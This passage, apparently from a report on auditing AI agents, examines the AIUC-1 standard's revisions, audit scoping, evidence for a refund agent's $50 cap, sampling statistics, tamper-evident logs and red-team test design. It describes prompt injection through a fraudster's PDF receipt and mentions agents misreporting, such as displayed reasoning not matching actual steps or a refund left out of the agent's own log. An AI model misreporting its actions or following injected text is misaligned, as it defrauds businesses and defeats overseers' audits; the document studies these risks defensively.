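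AIUC also merged two requirements into others that quarter. The registry text in the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation* still lists both numbers, marked "Retired", along with the requirement each was merged into. E007, on documenting approvals of system changes, became part of E004, on accountability for those changes. E014, on sharing transparency reports, became part of E017, on transparency documents.

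The mergers left some gaps. E004 now calls for the vendor to document approvals, but the control on recording those decisions is still listed under the retired E007, and neither of the "shoulds" under E004 mentions it. Sharing documents with outsiders now appears only among the "mays" of E017, which is itself optional. A buyer who cared about E014 would need to look up where it was moved and how it changed.

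CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* dates the April release to the 15th and says AIUC "updated or added" 14 requirements and 23 controls. The numbering shows that not all 14 requirements were new. CraftedTrust summarises the themes as approved interfaces, verified identities, logged actions and monitored third parties. All four appear in the July text: B006 and D003 restrict agents to approved Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, A003 covers agent identity, E015 covers records of what agents did, and E009 covers monitoring of outside connections.

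The 15 July release extended the standard to coding agents. It includes A008, on credentials and other secrets, and B010, on security flaws in generated code. Together they have eleven controls, of which six are worded as "should" and five as "may".

The totals indicate that A008 and B010 were added after January, and their subject suggests July. The July text has 53 numbered requirements, or 51 without the two retired ones. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, an entry in a catalogue of AI frameworks, lists 49 items for the January version, which is the number left after also removing A008 and B010. If they were added in July, the April version added no requirements, and its 14 changes were edits to more than a quarter of the existing list.

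Working backwards suggests that AIUC-1 had 51 requirements before the January mergers, 49 after them and 51 again in July. A vendor's claim to meet "all 51 requirements" includes A008 and B010 if it refers to the July text and they apply to the vendor's product, but the late 2025 text had neither. Only a claim about the July text therefore covers stored credentials, which the bank asked the shop about.

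AIUC scheduled the next release for 15 October 2026. Because the July filing predates that release, anyone who holds or reads a certificate from this autumn should check the change log, which AIUC publishes on its website and on GitHub.

### How coding agents led to new requirements

A coding agent writes software and often runs it. Much of AIUC-1 already applied to such agents, including the limits on tools and data. But a coding agent can do harm in ways that an agent that issues refunds can't, because other people may run its code months after the agent has finished.

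A developer might ask an agent to connect a program to a database and paste in the password. The agent might then write the password into source code that the developer later publishes. Under A008, the vendor should detect credentials in what users type, keep secrets out of generated files, and store any credentials the agent needs in a secure place, such as a dedicated secret manager. The storage control also suits the refund agent if the vendor's customer has to give it a key to the payment service, so an extension for one type of product can add work for another.

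B010 has three "should" items on flaws in the generated code itself. One covers common web vulnerabilities, for instance by having the agent write database queries that keep a visitor's input separate from the commands. Another covers logins and permissions, and the third covers dependencies, the outside packages a program relies on. Models sometimes invent a plausible package name, and an attacker who registers that name can get malicious code onto the machine of anyone who installs the package. AIUC suggests checking that each package exists in its registry before the agent recommends it, but that check fails once the attacker has registered the name.

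The control's wording allows measures of very different strength. To keep secrets out of generated code, a vendor can instruct the model not to include them, or scan each file and block it if the scan finds one. AIUC gives both as examples under the same control, but a scan is much stronger because a model can ignore an instruction.

AIUC also did not add a third-party test specifically for vulnerabilities in generated code. Its requirements for third-party testing cover attacks on the system, harmful and out-of-scope outputs, hallucinations, tool calls and the risks in the vendor's own taxonomy. If that taxonomy doesn't include insecure code, no third party has to measure how often the agent writes it.

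AIUC consulted Cursor, which makes a coding agent, on the extension. Cursor also helped to illustrate it while seeking certification. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published policies, detected a mention of AIUC-1 certification in Cursor's security policy on 27 August, six weeks after the July release. The version it recorded on 16 July mentioned only a SOC 2 report.

AIUC has good reason to consult a company like Cursor, which knows where its users paste passwords and which safeguards slow them down. But the company also learns early what AIUC is likely to ask for, and it can steer AIUC towards safeguards it already has. Cursor's quick certification doesn't show that either happened. Cursor may have had the safeguards for years, or the auditor may have used the April version of the standard. The policy doesn't show which version the auditor used, because it gives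 years for "ISO/IEC 27001:2022" and "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" but no version for AIUC-1.

### How often other publishers revise

| Standard | Versions | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 2005, 2013, 2022 | Eight or nine years between editions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | First edition; ISO reviews its standards at least every five years |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Technical specification April 2025, European standard December 2025 | Eight months from one to the other |
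| AI Controls Matrix | 1.0 in July 2025, followed by 1.1 | A minor revision, going by the number |
| AIUC-1 | January, April and July 2026, with the next scheduled for 15 October | Three months |

Publishers that update their standards slowly also give companies longer to adapt. Companies had three years, until 31 October 2025, to move their certificates to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. Both editions were in use for most of that time, but buyers could tell them apart by the year in the name.

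Management-system standards can go longer between revisions than controls that name a protocol. ISO/IEC 42001 can probably go five years without becoming useless, because a requirement to assess risks and assign responsibility doesn't depend on which protocol an agent uses.

### Whether every three months is too often

MCP provides the best recent argument for quarterly revision. A new version of the protocol came out on 28 July 2026, thirteen days after AIUC's July release. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes it as a break with the earlier standard. A server no longer has to keep track of a client's earlier requests, and direct discovery replaces the handshake that used to open a session. A control requiring vendors to end every MCP session after fifteen minutes would have needed rewriting at once. AIUC could do that in October, whereas a standard on ISO's schedule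 might keep the obsolete wording for years.

AIUC's July text is less specific than that. It calls for authentication and encryption on connections to MCP servers, which makes sense under either version. Careful wording can thus reduce the need for frequent revision. Frequent revision also doesn't guarantee that every part is current. The reference to NIST's 2023 attack taxonomy was out of date before 2026 began and was still there after three releases.

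New attacks are a weaker reason to revise a standard than new product capabilities. AIUC tests certified agents at least quarterly, and it can add a new kind of prompt injection to those tests without changing the requirements. New text is necessary when a product does something the standard didn't cover, as coding agents did, but that doesn't happen every three months.

New versions can make certificates harder for buyers to compare. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software for auditors, announced on 6 May that its agents had earned AIUC-1 certification. This was three weeks after the April release, and Fieldguide didn't say which version it had met. Since an audit takes time, the auditor may well have started with the January text. A competitor certified in August could have met a noticeably different list of requirements, but a buyer comparing the two announcements would see the same certificate.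 How much this matters depends on the product. B010 would be irrelevant if Fieldguide's agents don't write code, while the April changes on identity and logging could matter a great deal for agents that handle clients' financial records.

The full review of controls is annual, and by the end of a certificate's year AIUC will have published about four new versions of the standard. The quarterly tests may then be up to date while the evidence for the controls is almost a year old. Unless AIUC has someone check each new requirement between annual audits, a buyer should assume that the certificate covers the version used in the last annual audit. The unsigned wiki treats "AIUC-1 certified" as current to the latest quarterly release, which seems too generous.

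New releases also create work for the firms authorised to audit against AIUC-1. Schellman (2026) became the first on 3 February, and nine months later Sensiba (2026) still described itself as one of only a few. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer, then had to audit Cresta, a customer service platform, under AIUC's observation before it became fully accredited in November. For each release, these firms have to retrain staff, revise their checklists and decide what to do about audits already under way. Software can take over some of the clerical work, and AIUC says Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits, but auditors still have to decide whether a safeguard that satisfied the April wording also satisfies the July wording.

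Crosswalks, which map a standard's requirements to other frameworks, need updating too. The wiki lists nine frameworks to which AIUC maps its standard, including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix. Changing one requirement can make a row wrong in all nine crosswalks. Some commentary is already out of date. Mindgard's guide is presented as covering the specification as of mid-2026, but it highlights the January revision as the new one.

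A fast schedule favours companies that have the staff to follow it and companies that hear about changes early. Members of AIUC's consortium, which Schellman described in February as more than 60 security leaders from Fortune 500 companies, probably hear early. A small vendor outside the consortium has to wait for the release. If AIUC published a draft a month before each release, small vendors would get nearly the same notice, and AIUC would have very little extra work.

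### What a change log and a date can fix

Most of the confusion would go away if every certificate, and every public claim based on one, named the release of the standard. AIUC similarly recommended to the FSB that assurance records state "the version of the assessment criteria" and the date and scope of testing. AIUC's certificates may already name the release, but the public claims by Fieldguide and Cursor don't.

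With a date, the bank can see that the auditor used the January text. It can then check the change log, find that AIUC has since added a requirement on storing credentials, and ask the shop for evidence on that one point, which is much cheaper than a new audit. At the annual review, the auditor can also start with the items that changed.

Each entry in the change log should say whether the change clarifies a requirement, makes it stricter or creates a new one, because "updated or added" covers both a corrected typo and a new obligation. AIUC could also separate publication from enforcement, as PCI DSS does. It could keep publishing every quarter but make new requirements binding on one date each year, with exceptions for urgent problems. Certificates issued between those dates would then be based on the same mandatory requirements, and vendors could still adopt the new controls early.

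## Setting the scope of an audit and checking that controls operate

Once the vendor and the auditor know which release of the standard applies, they have to agree on what the auditor will examine. "The refund agent" is too vague, because within six months the agent on the shop's help page might run on three models with a dozen versions of its instructions, and a finding about one combination may not hold for another.

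### Drawing the boundary

AIUC told the FSB that an assessment of an agent may have to cover the model and its version, the prompts and guardrails, the documents and memory the agent draws on, its tools and credentials, any sub-agents, the approval steps, the limits on amounts and rates, the monitoring, and the production environment with its outside suppliers. AIUC added that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a particular deployment is under control.

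For the shop, a usable scope statement would name the release of the agent's software, the dated version of the model, the version of the system prompt, and the tools (order lookup, a PDF reader and the refund function with its $50 cap). It would also name the production servers and the account the agent uses to call the payment service. The model's date matters because developers often offer a model name that always points to the newest version, and a vendor that uses one can't tell the auditor which model will be running next month.

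A sensible way to set the audit's boundary is to follow one refund from the customer's message to the payment and include every component that can change whether the shop pays, whom it pays or how much. The PDF reader belongs inside because the fraudster's instruction came in through it. The admin page where an employee can raise the cap belongs inside too. The payroll system can stay out. Suppliers are harder to include because a small vendor's auditor won't get access to the company that trained the model. SOC 2 auditors can leave out a supplier's controls if they state the omission in the report and list what the company relies on the supplier to do.

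The vendor proposes the audit's boundary and has a reason to keep it small. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which one to certify, and with which tools and data flows. AIUC proposed definitions of both "AI agent" and "agentic system" to the FSB, so it could fairly easily add one to the standard. *In-Scope Systems*, a glossary entry on SOC 2 by the vendor Agency, describes companies exploiting the same freedom by having only one of their three products audited, or by presenting a well-protected set of servers that never holds customer data.

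An agent gives a vendor more ways to narrow the scope of an audit. If the vendor leaves out the PDF reader, the auditor examines an agent that reads only typed messages and never opens the fraudster's receipt. If the audit covers a test copy, that copy may have a cap that the production system lacks. AIUC decides which requirements apply based on the system's capabilities, so leaving out a tool that writes code could also remove the requirement on insecure code. The auditor's report could be truthful in each case.

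Scope statements can also mislead when no one intends them to. A sample statement in Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* names a product, the "Debra AI Agent solution", but the certification body would certify the management system through which the company runs that product. A hurried buyer could easily think the certificate covers the agent itself.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines give auditors some checks against this. An auditor of an application provider asks whether the audit's scope explicitly includes the AI functionality. If a company offers an existing SOC 2 or ISO report as evidence, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has the auditor confirm that the report covers the relevant systems. For a bank that buys the refund agent, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* adds interviews about what staff do when a supplier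 updates its model.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard template for describing the audit itself rather than the system. Its six features include scope and the auditor's access to resources, and it calls for justifications, limitations and assumptions throughout. The vendor could still leave the PDF reader out of the scope, but an auditor using the template would have to list the omission and give a reason.

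The auditor also has to check that the agent in the scope statement is the one serving customers. Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that records of the agent's runs would settle this if they contained identifiers for the model, the tool definitions and each control, such as the approval step, and those identifiers matched the documented versions. They point out that NIST's draft templates for AI documentation cover only datasets and models, so a vendor using these templates has no set place to record which version of the approval step was in force.

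### What a questionnaire shows

Many buyers never see audit evidence, only an unaudited questionnaire such as the AI-CAIQ from Level 1 of STAR for AI. The answers show what the provider is willing to claim in public. An admission that it doesn't limit tool calls saves the buyer weeks, and if the provider lies in a public registry, its customers can use the entry against it in a dispute. But honest answers can also be wrong. For example, a compliance manager may write that the shop caps refunds at $50 without knowing that an engineer switched the cap off.

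Software checks the answers for the Valid-AI-ted badge, but the Cloud Security Alliance doesn't explain on its programme page how the scoring works. Software that works from the questionnaire could catch blank, vague or contradictory answers, which would help buyers because many questionnaires are badly filled in. It couldn't tell whether the cap is on, because a provider could clearly and completely describe a control that it never built. The badge therefore gives buyers reason to expect a more readable questionnaire, but hardly any evidence that the controls operate.

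### Kinds of evidence

An auditor has to check whether a company's system does what the company claims. The table lists kinds of evidence for the claim that an agent can't refund more than $50, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows about the cap | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Management wants a cap | Nobody built it |
| Screenshot | A settings page displayed a cap at one moment | The page may belong to a test system |
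| Exported configuration | The system held that setting at the time of the export | The refund function may ignore the setting |
| Code review | The code compares each amount with the cap before it pays | Production may run other code, or a second route may skip the check |
| Live demonstration | The system refused a $51 refund while the auditor watched | The vendor chose the case, and the cap may have been off last month |
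| Logs over a period | How the system handled real refunds for months | Entries may be missing, or nobody may have asked for more than $50 |
| The auditor's own re-performance | The system refused requests that the auditor chose and sent | The result holds for the day of the test |

The order is rough because the items are evidence of different things. A code review is strong evidence of design effectiveness but doesn't show whether the cap was on in August. Logs cover August but may contain no request that triggered the cap. To conclude that the cap operated all year, an auditor needs the evidence in both of the last two rows and a record of every change to the code and the setting in between.

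The table omits interviews because they mostly help the auditor decide where to look. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines on secure development have the auditor start by reading the policy and interviewing the people who run the process. The auditor then obtains a list of every model the company developed or modified in the period, and compares it with training logs, code repositories and deployment systems to make sure nothing is missing. After that, the auditor picks a sample and inspects its records. A hurried auditor would be most tempted to skip the comparison, but without it the company can keep a badly handled model off the list.

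Auditors often use exported configurations as evidence because software can check them in bulk, but the checks are still crude. Zhao and colleagues used their own benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations to test how well such checks spot agents with more privileges than they need. A combination of five rules based on OWASP's guidance scored 0.65 overall on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration as excessive scored 0.60, and did better than the rules on two of the six data sources. An auditor who runs such a scanner on the shop's agent still has to read the configuration.

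Agents also produce written accounts of their own reasoning, which older systems didn't. AIUC advised the FSB against accepting a statement such as "I checked that the order belonged to this customer" as evidence that the check took place, because the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took. It recommended that firms rely on records of inputs and outputs, tool calls with their parameters and results, the outcome of each policy check, human approvals, and the consequences. A model's summary can supplement those records as an unverified explanation.

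Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in AIUC-1's domains on safety and societal harm. The wording of the two requirements on societal harm supports him, since under both the vendor must "implement or document" guardrails. He recommends that buyers ask which tests the assessors ran in those two domains.

The order of steps in an AIUC-1 engagement also limits the evidence. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps the vendor close the gaps it has found, then runs technical tests, and the audit of the evidence comes last. A vendor that built its refund cap three weeks before the audit can't have six months of logs for it. The auditor can judge the cap's design and watch it work, but can say little about how it operates over time, so a buyer should ask how long each important control had been running before the audit.

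### The refund controls, one at a time

AIUC's refund example for the FSB lists the evidence for four controls under D003 and one test under D004. It doesn't specify how rigorously an auditor should check them, though what the audit shows depends mostly on that.

For all of these controls, the auditor needs to know what enforces the limit. It may be only a sentence in the model's instructions, which text in a PDF can lead the model to ignore. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a stronger arrangement, in which software authorises every tool call before running it and identifies both the agent making the call and the user it is acting for. To find out which arrangement the shop has, the auditor can bypass the model and use the agent's credentials to send refund requests for test orders directly to the refund function. If a $51 request succeeds, the $50 limit depends entirely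 on the model following its instructions.

D003.1 covers approved tools and the checks on their parameters, and the evidence for it is the configuration of both. A careful auditor exports the list of approved tools from production instead of accepting a screenshot, then tries to call a function that isn't on it, such as one that changes a customer's bank details. The auditor also tries to refund another customer's order. Both calls should fail, and the auditor should confirm with the payment processor that no money moved, because an agent can report a refusal after the payment has gone through. If the refund succeeds, the auditor has to decide whether the control is still met, since AIUC calls for parameter checks without specifying which ones.

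An auditor checking D003.2, which covers rate limits and transaction caps, learns more by requesting refunds than by reading the line in a settings file that sets the maximum to $50. The auditor requests exactly $50, which should succeed, and then $51, which should be refused. Two refunds of $30 on the same order would show whether the cap applies to the order or only to each payment. If the shop allows twenty refunds an hour, the auditor requests a twenty-first, then opens a new conversation and tries again in case the count resets. It also helps to send several requests at once, because a counter that updates only after each payment can let them all through.

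The evidence for D003.3 is the record of tool calls. Reading last week's entries shows only that the shop logs something. According to AERF (2026), a project that publishes a format for signed records of agent actions, AIUC expects each entry to include the server, the tool's name and version, the input parameters and the time. AERF wants AIUC to accept its format as evidence, so it isn't neutral. If its summary is right, an entry for the $51 request would include the amount but not necessarily whether the system paid or refused, because results and authorisation decisions come under E015.2, which is optional. The auditor can check the shop's log by looking up the refused requests from the earlier tests. If they aren't there, the log can't show that the cap ever blocked anything.

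If the vendor selected the optional control on human approval, D003.4, the auditor should try calling the refund function without approval for an amount that requires it, rather than rely on a screenshot of a dialog with an "Approve" button. A more revealing test is to have an employee approve a $60 refund and then change the amount to $600 before the payment runs. If $600 goes out, the software checked that somebody had clicked a button but not what they had agreed to. The times of past approvals can also show whether employees review the requests, since someone who approved 300 refunds in ten minutes didn't read them.

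The evidence for D004.1, the outside test of tool calls, is the assessor's report. Beyond the result and the date, the auditor should check that the assessor tested the version in scope, with the PDF reader switched on and the refund function connected, and that somebody set the pass mark before the results came in. Each attempted call should have a matching entry in the shop's own log. AIUC also wants the report to cover the findings, the repairs and retest, the remaining risk and any conditions on approval. It leaves the institution that deploys the agent to decide whether that risk is acceptable. The number of attacks needed for a meaningful test is a separate statistical problem.

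### How many refunds to check

Auditors seldom check every transaction. Suppose the agent issued 10,000 refunds in a quarter, and the auditor picks 25 at random and finds that all of them followed the refund policy. If a share p of all refunds broke the policy, the chance that a random refund is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that all 25 are fine is (1 − p)^25. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

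p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

If an auditor checks a random sample of 25 refunds and all of them followed the policy, the 95% upper bound on the deviation rate, the share of all refunds that broke the policy, is about 11%. If the rate were above 11.3%, a clean sample of 25 would turn up less than 5% of the time. The true rate may well be zero, but the sample can't rule out a rate of 11%, which would be about 1,100 bad refunds out of 10,000.

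| Random sample | Upper bound, no deviations found | Upper bound, one deviation found | Chance of catching at least one of 10 bad refunds in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% | 2.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 26% |

The last column applies to the fraudster, whose ten fraudulent refunds among 10,000 are a deviation rate of 0.1%. An auditor who sampled 25 refunds would almost certainly miss them. Sampling is good at detecting a control that fails often but close to useless for detecting rare failures, which can be the more expensive ones.

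The arithmetic also rests on assumptions that an audit can easily violate. The auditor must draw the sample at random from a complete list, which rules out samples supplied by the vendor or picked by the auditor as "representative". The auditor must also be able to recognise a deviation when examining one. The list should be much longer than the sample, although a shorter list would only make the bound more cautious than necessary. The result describes one quarter and carries over to the next only if the agent and its customers stay much the same, which is hard to assume if the vendor changes models in between.

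Most refunds don't test the cap. If all 25 customers asked for less than $50, the auditor has learned nothing about what happens at $51. To check the cap, the auditor needs to look at attempts above $50. There might be four of these or none, so the auditor has to send some requests personally. Ordinary customers also don't behave like attackers, so a low deviation rate among their refunds doesn't predict how the agent would handle the fraudster.

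Auditors have no good reason to sample for many checks on an agent. Sampling began when somebody had to pull each voucher from a filing cabinet, but a single database query can check all 10,000 refunds against the cap and the customer who placed the order. Sampling still makes sense when a person has to judge each case, for example whether the customer's evidence of a lost parcel justified the refund. For a fixed rule in code, auditors often test each kind of case once and then verify that nobody changed the code during the period. This works for the cap, because the same input always gives the same result, but not for the model's own decisions, which can change with the wording of a message.

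### When a log can settle a claim

Whether auditors check a sample of refunds or all of them, they work from a list that the agent or the team running it often wrote. Zhao and colleagues ask when such records can settle a claim. They start from an old rule of assurance work that an auditor needs suitable criteria and obtainable evidence before accepting a job. They define a claim about an agent as auditable only if somebody has specified four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

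The claim "A person approves every large refund" can't be audited as written. An auditable version might be "For every refund above $50 that the agent issued in September, an employee gave an approval naming the order and the amount before the refund was paid, as version 3 of the refund policy requires." An auditor could check this against the payment processor's list of refunds and the log of a separate approval service. The vendor may be reluctant to publish this narrower claim, which excludes refunds of $50 or less and every month except September.

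An auditor can reach three verdicts. The records contradict the claim if they show even one genuine refund that broke the policy. They support it if there is evidence that they captured every refund in scope and each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. For example, if the shop lost its approval log for one hour in a server move, a refund from that hour with no approval on file is undecidable. Reporting a violation would be a mistake because the approval may have existed, but the lost log is a separate finding.

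Zhao and colleagues give the example of a document agent at a firm that claims a person approves every external email. They made up the records for teaching and ran no agent. In one episode, the agent's log contains a confirmation clicked in the chat window, which shows only that the interface recorded an event under somebody's account. The server that issues permissions has no approval covering the email, although the firm's policy requires one that names the recipient and the attachment. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim for the whole month.

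Tying authorisation to a call's arguments means that the record of a refund has to contain the order and the amount, because an approval for "a refund" could cover $60 or $600. Some emerging standards don't require this detail. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force on agent authorisation sets seven minimum fields for audit records, but Zhao and colleagues point out that these include the action and not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. An auditor couldn't use such a log to test the shop's refund cap.

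In another episode, the agent's log is signed, and each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so later edits to an entry break the chain. The log passes every check and records three emails, but the mail gateway, which another team runs and every external email must pass through, recorded four. This kind of cryptography protects the integrity of the entries, but it can't show that the log is complete because it can't reveal an entry that nobody wrote. AERF's demonstration has the same limit. Changing one character of a claim number in a signed record makes its checking program reject the record, but AERF acknowledges that the format doesn't protect against an issuer who signs false statements.

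An auditor who reads only the agent's log cannot tell whether every refund in September had an approval. If the agent paid one refund without approval and left it out of the log, the log would be identical to one from a September in which every refund was approved. The auditor would have to reach the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in one of them. Signing the entries doesn't help, because the signed entries would also be identical. Zhao and colleagues prove this under stated assumptions, mainly that the independent record is accurate and that the agent's team cannot alter it. Whether a given record meets that assumption depends on who could have altered it.

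Zhao and colleagues also cite a little experimental evidence, from a 2026 preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the logs of the software that runs an agent. A chain of fingerprints over the software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The cases were few and artificial, but the result fits the argument.

So the auditor needs a second record, and the shop's payment processor has one. It lists every refund it pays, for its own purposes and on its own servers. The auditor can check each list against the other. If only the processor recorded a refund, that suggests the agent's log has a gap or somebody else used the agent's account. If only the agent recorded it, the payment may have failed. Many agents have no independent second record. For an agent that edits documents or answers questions, the vendor may have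 to create one by routing the agent's actions through a separate gateway, and it will still miss actions that bypass both the gateway and the agent's log.

Zhao and colleagues respond to the objection that all this asks too much of a small vendor, and that having a person approve each action would be simpler. They argue that people who approve every action may stop reading, and that an approval for a defined batch is just as easy to check. At the shop, for example, a manager could approve forty named refunds at once. No record can show whether the manager understood them, and logs can't settle whether the agent followed vaguer policies, such as a rule that it must never disclose identifying information.

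Zhao and colleagues did not test their method, but they describe a suitable test. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields or whole logs and re-sign a shortened log. They would measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often auditors wrongly declared a claim contradicted, and how long each check took.

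## Testing an agent by attacking it

Even complete records of ordinary refunds don't show how the agent would handle a fraudster, so AIUC-1 certification also includes adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the agent. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate means little unless the tester states how many attempts the attacker had and what kind of attacker it was.

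### Designing the test

The tester starts from a list of threats. One entry for the refund agent might be "an outsider gets a refund for somebody else's order". To turn it into a test case, the tester sets up a mock shop and customers, gives the agent an ordinary task such as a complaint about a lost parcel, and puts hostile text somewhere the agent will read it. The tester also decides in advance what counts as a successful attack, such as a stand-in payment service paying the refund. One threat can need hundreds of cases, because the text could arrive in a message, a receipt or an order note, and the agent may handle a polite complaint in English differently from an angry one in Polish.

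Testers next decide how much access the attacker has. A tester with an ordinary customer's access sees only the agent's replies. A harder test assumes someone who knows the agent's instructions and its list of tools, as a former employee might. Testers also set the number of attempts, the time available, and whether the attacker sees the result of one attempt before making the next. A person who can revise after every refusal is much more dangerous than a script that sends 100 fixed messages.

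The pass threshold should depend on how much harm a successful attack could do. If ordinary code checks that each order belongs to the customer in the conversation, the shop might tolerate a model that follows hostile text once in 500 attempts, since the payment service would reject the refund. The same rate would be far too high for an agent that can change customers' bank details without such a check. Test results are therefore more useful if they count separately how often the model requested a forbidden refund and how often the money moved. A vendor that reports only the second number can hide a weak model behind a good check, and the shop would be exposed if someone later removed the check.

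After scoring, the vendor fixes what failed and the tester attacks the agent again. The retest should repeat the failed cases to check the fixes, and add new cases because a vendor that has seen the failed ones could block only those. An agent that failed forty cases could then pass all forty and still be vulnerable to similar attacks.

Written rules can protect this process from pressure by the vendor. At UMass Chan Medical School's laboratory for assessing AI systems, the rules let an applicant check the draft report for factual mistakes, but this doesn't change the criteria, which the laboratory set beforehand. The applicant may also fix deficiencies and ask for more testing.

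Agent testing has no generally accepted specification of this kind. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked specifications for rigorous red-teaming second among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and, as the paper discloses, could profit from the recommendation. The wider group produced the ranking, but Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop.

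### What AIUC-1 requires

Six requirements in the July text cover this kind of testing.

| Requirement | What the tester tries to find |
|---|---|
| B001 | Hostile inputs that work, including prompt injection |
| C010 | Harmful outputs, such as offensive content, bias or high-risk advice |
| C011 | Outputs outside the agent's purpose, such as healthcare advice from a refund agent |
| C012 | Other high-risk outputs that the vendor listed in its own risk taxonomy |
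| D002 | Hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model makes up |
| D004 | Tool calls that are unauthorised, reach restricted information or exceed the agent's remit |

All six requirements call for tests at least once a quarter, and AIUC words the controls on testing as "shoulds". For five of them, AIUC also wants the vendor to appoint qualified third parties and keep records of their qualifications and independence. The exception is B001, which mentions third-party testing in its title but not in the requirement or its controls. On the wording alone, a vendor could argue that its own staff may carry out the prompt injection tests.

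The list is also narrower than the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's recommendations to the FSB. Those included recurring tests of how agents interact with each other and how they recover from failures, but none of the six requirements mentions either kind of test.

In practice, AIUC runs the tests itself. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani and his colleague David Meyer described the process in *The Trust Gap in AI*, an episode of the podcast Security & GRC Decoded. An assessment takes about eight weeks once the vendor is ready, and the first four are spent on technical tests. AIUC's staff study what the agent does and which data it can reach, then choose scenarios that each combine a risk, such as leaking data, with a type of attack. They decide how often each scenario should occur so that the mix resembles what the agent would meet in production. Then they run the prompts and grade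 the answers.

Meyer says that AIUC combines this "black-box" testing with "white-box" testing. Meyer uses "white-box" to mean reading the code to see which guardrails the vendor has built, whereas testers often use it to mean attacking with inside knowledge. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that anyone attacked the agent with knowledge of its instructions.

Dattani says AIUC keeps the testing in-house because it is hard to tell whether others ran the tests rigorously, graded them accurately and covered all the risks. Buyers have the same difficulty judging AIUC's own tests, and AIUC earns money from the certificates. AIUC says it is working on a way to let others run the tests and submit evidence, and Dattani cites the early payment card standards as a model.

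AIUC sets no pass threshold for any of the six requirements in the July text, though one may exist in the more detailed evidence items in its online registry. The results go into an audit report of about 100 pages, which vendors typically pass on to customers, and AIUC appends new results each quarter. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that pursued certification, writes that the standard produces "quantified pass/fail rates across defined risk categories", so buyers can reasonably ask for those rates too.

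Public statements about AIUC-1 tend to mention only how much testing was done, not how often the attacks worked. Schellman refers to thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and Sensiba to thousands of adversarial prompts. UiPath, which sells automation software, cites more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios in its press release.

### What 2,000 clean tests show

Suppose one agent faced 2,000 independent scenarios and failed none. The calculation used for a clean sample of refunds also gives a 95% upper bound on p, the chance that any one attack succeeds:

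p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015

The test is therefore consistent with an attack success rate of up to about 0.15% per attempt. This sounds small, but an attacker can try more than once. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^1000 ≈ 0.78

Even 2,000 clean tests can't rule out a 78% chance that the agent would fall to an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts. The true rate could be much lower than 0.15%, or zero, so this doesn't mean that the agent will probably fall. The next table gives the same calculation for other numbers of tests.

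| Independent tests, no failures | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 45% | 99.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 14% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 26% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% |

As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about 58 tests in which the attack fails for every attempt the attacker might make, to keep the attacker's worst-case chance of success at 5%. Software can run the 58,400 tests needed to cover 1,000 attempts on a chatbot, but each test takes longer when an agent has to read documents and call tools.

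The total can also overstate how much testing each risk received. UiPath's 2,000 scenarios covered a suite that includes three products. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* lists the risks tested, including hallucinations, tool misuse, data leakage, prompt injection and inappropriate content. If the testers had divided the scenarios evenly among three products and those five risks, each combination would have had about 133. With no failures in 133 tests, the upper bound is 2.2% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts at that rate would succeed 89% of the time. UiPath's testers may have divided the scenarios quite differently, so a buyer who cares about one product and one risk would want to know how many tested that combination.

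The upper bound also depends on the tests being independent. A tester can easily turn 20 attack ideas into 2,000 prompts by writing 100 versions of each. If the versions of one idea always succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run only 20 tests, and the upper bound is 14%. In actual test sets, the versions are probably partly independent, so a buyer learns more from the number of distinct ideas than from the number of prompts.

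### Why a real attacker breaks the calculation

Even with independent tests, the bound holds only for attempts that come at random from the same mix as the tests. A fraudster instead reads the agent's replies, drops what failed, develops what nearly worked, and repeats what worked.

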